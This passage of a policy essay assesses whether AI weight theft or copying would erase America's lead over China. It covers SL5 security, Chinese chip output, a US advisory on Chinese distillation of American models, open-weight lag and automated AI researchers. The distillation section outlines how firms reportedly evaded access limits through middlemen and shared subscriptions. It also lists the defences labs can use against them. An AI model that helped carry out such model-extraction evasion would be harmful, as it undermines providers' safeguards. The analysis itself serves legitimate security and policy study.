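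In mid-2026, experts were still asking for much of this help. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. The paper also calls for the government to share classified warnings with labs and pay for defences that companies can't justify commercially. Some of its writers disclose that they work for Irregular and could profit from its advice. IFP, an American think tank, has published a similar proposal for a national sprint to SL5.

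The lack of such a programme by July 2026 is consistent with Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he expects The Project to start in 2027 at the earliest. But starting that late is a problem for his plan, because the Task Force, which began in March 2025, is allowing three to four years just to make SL5 possible. If The Project started in 2027 and took as long, it would be ready in 2030 or 2031, at least two years after he now predicts superintelligence, in 2028. It could be ready sooner by building on the Task Force's work, but only if the labs and their chip suppliers begin the slowest parts before the government steps in.

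## Evidence on whether copying would erase the lead

If state-proof security arrives late, the damage will depend on what China can do with the files it steals. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another country can close it overnight by stealing weights, copying methods or distilling models. But Parrack thinks America's real advantage is its chips, which a hacker cannot copy.

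### Whether China could run what it stole

An automated AI researcher is most useful to a country that can run millions of copies of it, and Aschenbrenner expects China to be able to do so. In Situational Awareness, he argues that the main limit on the largest computing clusters will be industrial capacity, above all electricity. In the decade before 2024, China added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

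He also thinks Chinese chips are good enough. China can make them with a 7-nanometre process, the one used for Nvidia's A100, and he estimates that they cost two to three times as much for the same performance. By his figures, manufacturing makes up less than 20% of Nvidia's price, and chips are at most 60% of the cost of a data centre. Chip manufacturing is then at most 12% of the total, so tripling its cost would make the data centre less than a quarter more expensive, which a determined government could afford. But Aschenbrenner called the number of chips China could make a critical open question, and later evidence points to a severe shortage.

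*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's main chip for 2026 has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power of Huawei's output is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Chinese companies probably won't have their own before 2030.

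Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites the same ratio, 4%, for 2026 and projects a fall to 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter export controls, so the similar figure from Epoch AI's researchers is useful corroboration.

The gap between the two countries is smaller than the one between the two companies, because Chinese firms also use American chips. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about seven to one, a little below Parrack's nine to one. Some of China's access to these chips is illegal. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent American chips in Southeast Asia, and Anthropic says current controls don't prevent this.

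Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, test more directly whether China is outbuilding the United States. They studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate that it has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and they expect the Huawei site to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

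China does have the electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of the country's power supply. But abundant power only partly makes up for inefficient chips and can't replace missing ones. Aschenbrenner has so far been right about China's power supply, but he misjudged which shortage would matter most.

However, his forecast was about a China that had decided to race, which may not have happened yet. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that American companies are trying to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China wants cheap models that spread widely. The United States loosened its controls on some chips in late 2025, but by April 2026 China had not bought any of them. China could quickly reverse that policy if the United States still allowed the sales,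 but it would need longer to build an advanced chip industry.

### Whether a theft would bring China level for long

A file of weights doesn't contain the experience of the people who trained the model. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and need engineers with decades of experience to keep them running.

Aschenbrenner replies that AI know-how has two layers. The lower layer is the engineering skill to manage a huge training run, which he thinks Chinese labs already have. The upper layer is the recipe, such as the model's design and the right balance of size and data, which he says someone could explain in a one-hour call. Chinese labs have since trained models that come within months of the American ones, so he seems to be right about the engineering. His claim that the recipe could be passed on in a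 call is harder to check, because outsiders can't tell which methods Chinese labs took and which they developed themselves.

Lohn expects know-how to become easier to steal. As companies reorganise their work around AI agents, they put into digital form what only their engineers used to know, and hackers can copy it. Know-how also protects a lead least if the stolen weights are those of an automated AI researcher, the theft Aschenbrenner fears most, because the model would supply much of the know-how itself.

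China would still have an enormous research effort with fewer chips. With a ninth of America's computing power, it would have the equivalent of about 11 million researchers, each as capable as the 100 million in Aschenbrenner's American fleet.

Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and that this would make its research only about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, if a single theft erased the American lab's lead, it would do as much research in the next six months as the Chinese lab would do in 11.4 months, putting it more than five months ahead again.

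The American lab would need nearly seven months of work to build a new lead big enough for it to pause for six months without falling behind. Aschenbrenner thinks the whole intelligence explosion might take a year or less, so much of it could be over by then. This supports his view that staying just ahead of a thief would probably bring only a "pyrrhic victory", with no time for safety.

### Copying without breaking in

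The copying that American officials describe in most detail is distillation, which doesn't require stolen weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation. The agencies say the six companies drew billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, starting by late 2024 and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

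According to the agencies, the companies got around American restrictions through a grey market of middlemen called "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a large amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

The advisory is good evidence that the American government takes distillation seriously, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar accusations. But at least one detail looks wrong, because the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic didn't release it until September 2025. A company can also use a rival's outputs without depending on them.

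China's Commerce Ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American firms' own reports show that they distil Chinese models heavily. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies, but also offered talks. Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry called the claims smears.

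The charge of a double standard is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, while the American companies forbid distillation of theirs. The ministry's legal argument is stronger. Lohn says it is uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage cover distillation.

Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier only needs the model's answers. SL5 would keep the weights on an isolated network, but a company that sells access to a model still has to send out the model's answers. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't help much, because a billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, a five-hundredth of the two terabytes a large model's weights might fill.

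The agencies advise labs to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Anthropic adds that a lab needs a minimum of computing power to distil effectively, so chip controls also help against distillation.

Distillation, unlike theft, works only on models that outsiders can use. In April 2026 Lohn pointed out that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have to steal it even to find out what it could do. If a lab kept an automated AI researcher for its own use, rivals could not distil it.

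One commenter in a 2026 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's predictions suggested that distilling a model may for now be cheaper and easier than stealing its weights. That would help explain why no state is confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights. It also means China's incentive to steal could rise sharply once American labs stop selling access to their best models.

### How large the lead is now

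*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone may download, with the best closed models available to the public. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

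Other measures give a longer lead. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can't train a model on questions it hasn't seen.

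These figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that American labs may have reached the same scores in private months earlier, so the true American lead is probably longer than the public one. Chinese labs also keep some of their best models private, which would shorten the lead, though probably by less than the unreleased American models lengthen it.

Even ten months is less than half of the two years Aschenbrenner wants. A six-month safety pause would use up most of a ten-month lead, and it would leave the United States about three months behind if the lead is only 93 days. So the country doesn't yet have the healthy lead his plan requires, and a theft today could erase several months of its lead at most. The greater danger is that copying will prevent a longer lead from developing.

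*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, blames distillation for the short lead. It argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, which fits a cycle of Chinese labs copying each new American model and then releasing their own. The timing does fit, but published research, smuggled chips and skilled Chinese researchers could produce the same pattern.

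According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and the American labs moved in November 2026 to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once, which may allow a better test. If the measures work and the gap still doesn't widen, copying probably wasn't what kept it small.

### How close the automated AI researcher is

A theft would matter far more if the stolen model could do AI research by itself, which models cannot yet do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff. This is only indirect evidence about research inside a lab, because Epoch AI studies AI progress and doesn't train leading models.

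Models do better at technical work with a clear test of success. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in another Epoch AI experiment, Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by itself, for about $1,000 each. Parrack thinks AI has become increasingly useful in AI research too, though that work differs from hacking a browser.

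A thief who took a leading public model in late 2026 would therefore probably get one that can do capable engineering work but can't replace a research staff, and it would be out of date within months. The labs' unreleased models may come closer to doing all of a researcher's work. If OpenAI is right to expect automated researchers by 2028, a theft in 2027 or 2028 could be worth much more.

### Whether any lead would last

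In 2024, the writer Sam Harsimony expected rivals to catch up over time, while Mowshowitz expected the leader to pull further ahead unless someone stole the weights. The public gap has stayed at a few months since early 2025, which fits Harsimony's view better so far. But Mowshowitz's view depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that effect has only begun. Anthropic similarly expects America's larger supply of chips to lead to better methods, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments. Distillation complicates Mowshowitz's view because it lets rivals follow closely without stealing weights.

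In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do with a lead if it got one. He supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. Other countries then know that AGI is possible, keep learning how to build it, and can borrow, steal or imitate the first system. Gwern says the United States could meanwhile hack Chinese AI projects, seek support for air strikes on them, buy China off by sharing the technology, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth while China catches up. He doubts that advocates of racing have chosen one of these options, or that a government would carry out the choice when something easier was available.

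Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to get China to accept his proposed deal. It resembles Gwern's option of buying China off, but China would have to accept limits on dangerous systems in return. The deal depends on China believing it has lost. If Chinese leaders expected to have their own copy of the system within months, they would have little reason to accept permanent limits.

The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging than Aschenbrenner suggests when he cites it as proof that a leader can set the rules. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to give them up eventually if an international authority took control of atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused. It was already working on its own bomb, with the help of designs its spies had taken from Los Alamos. Governments signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968,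 when five countries already had the bomb.
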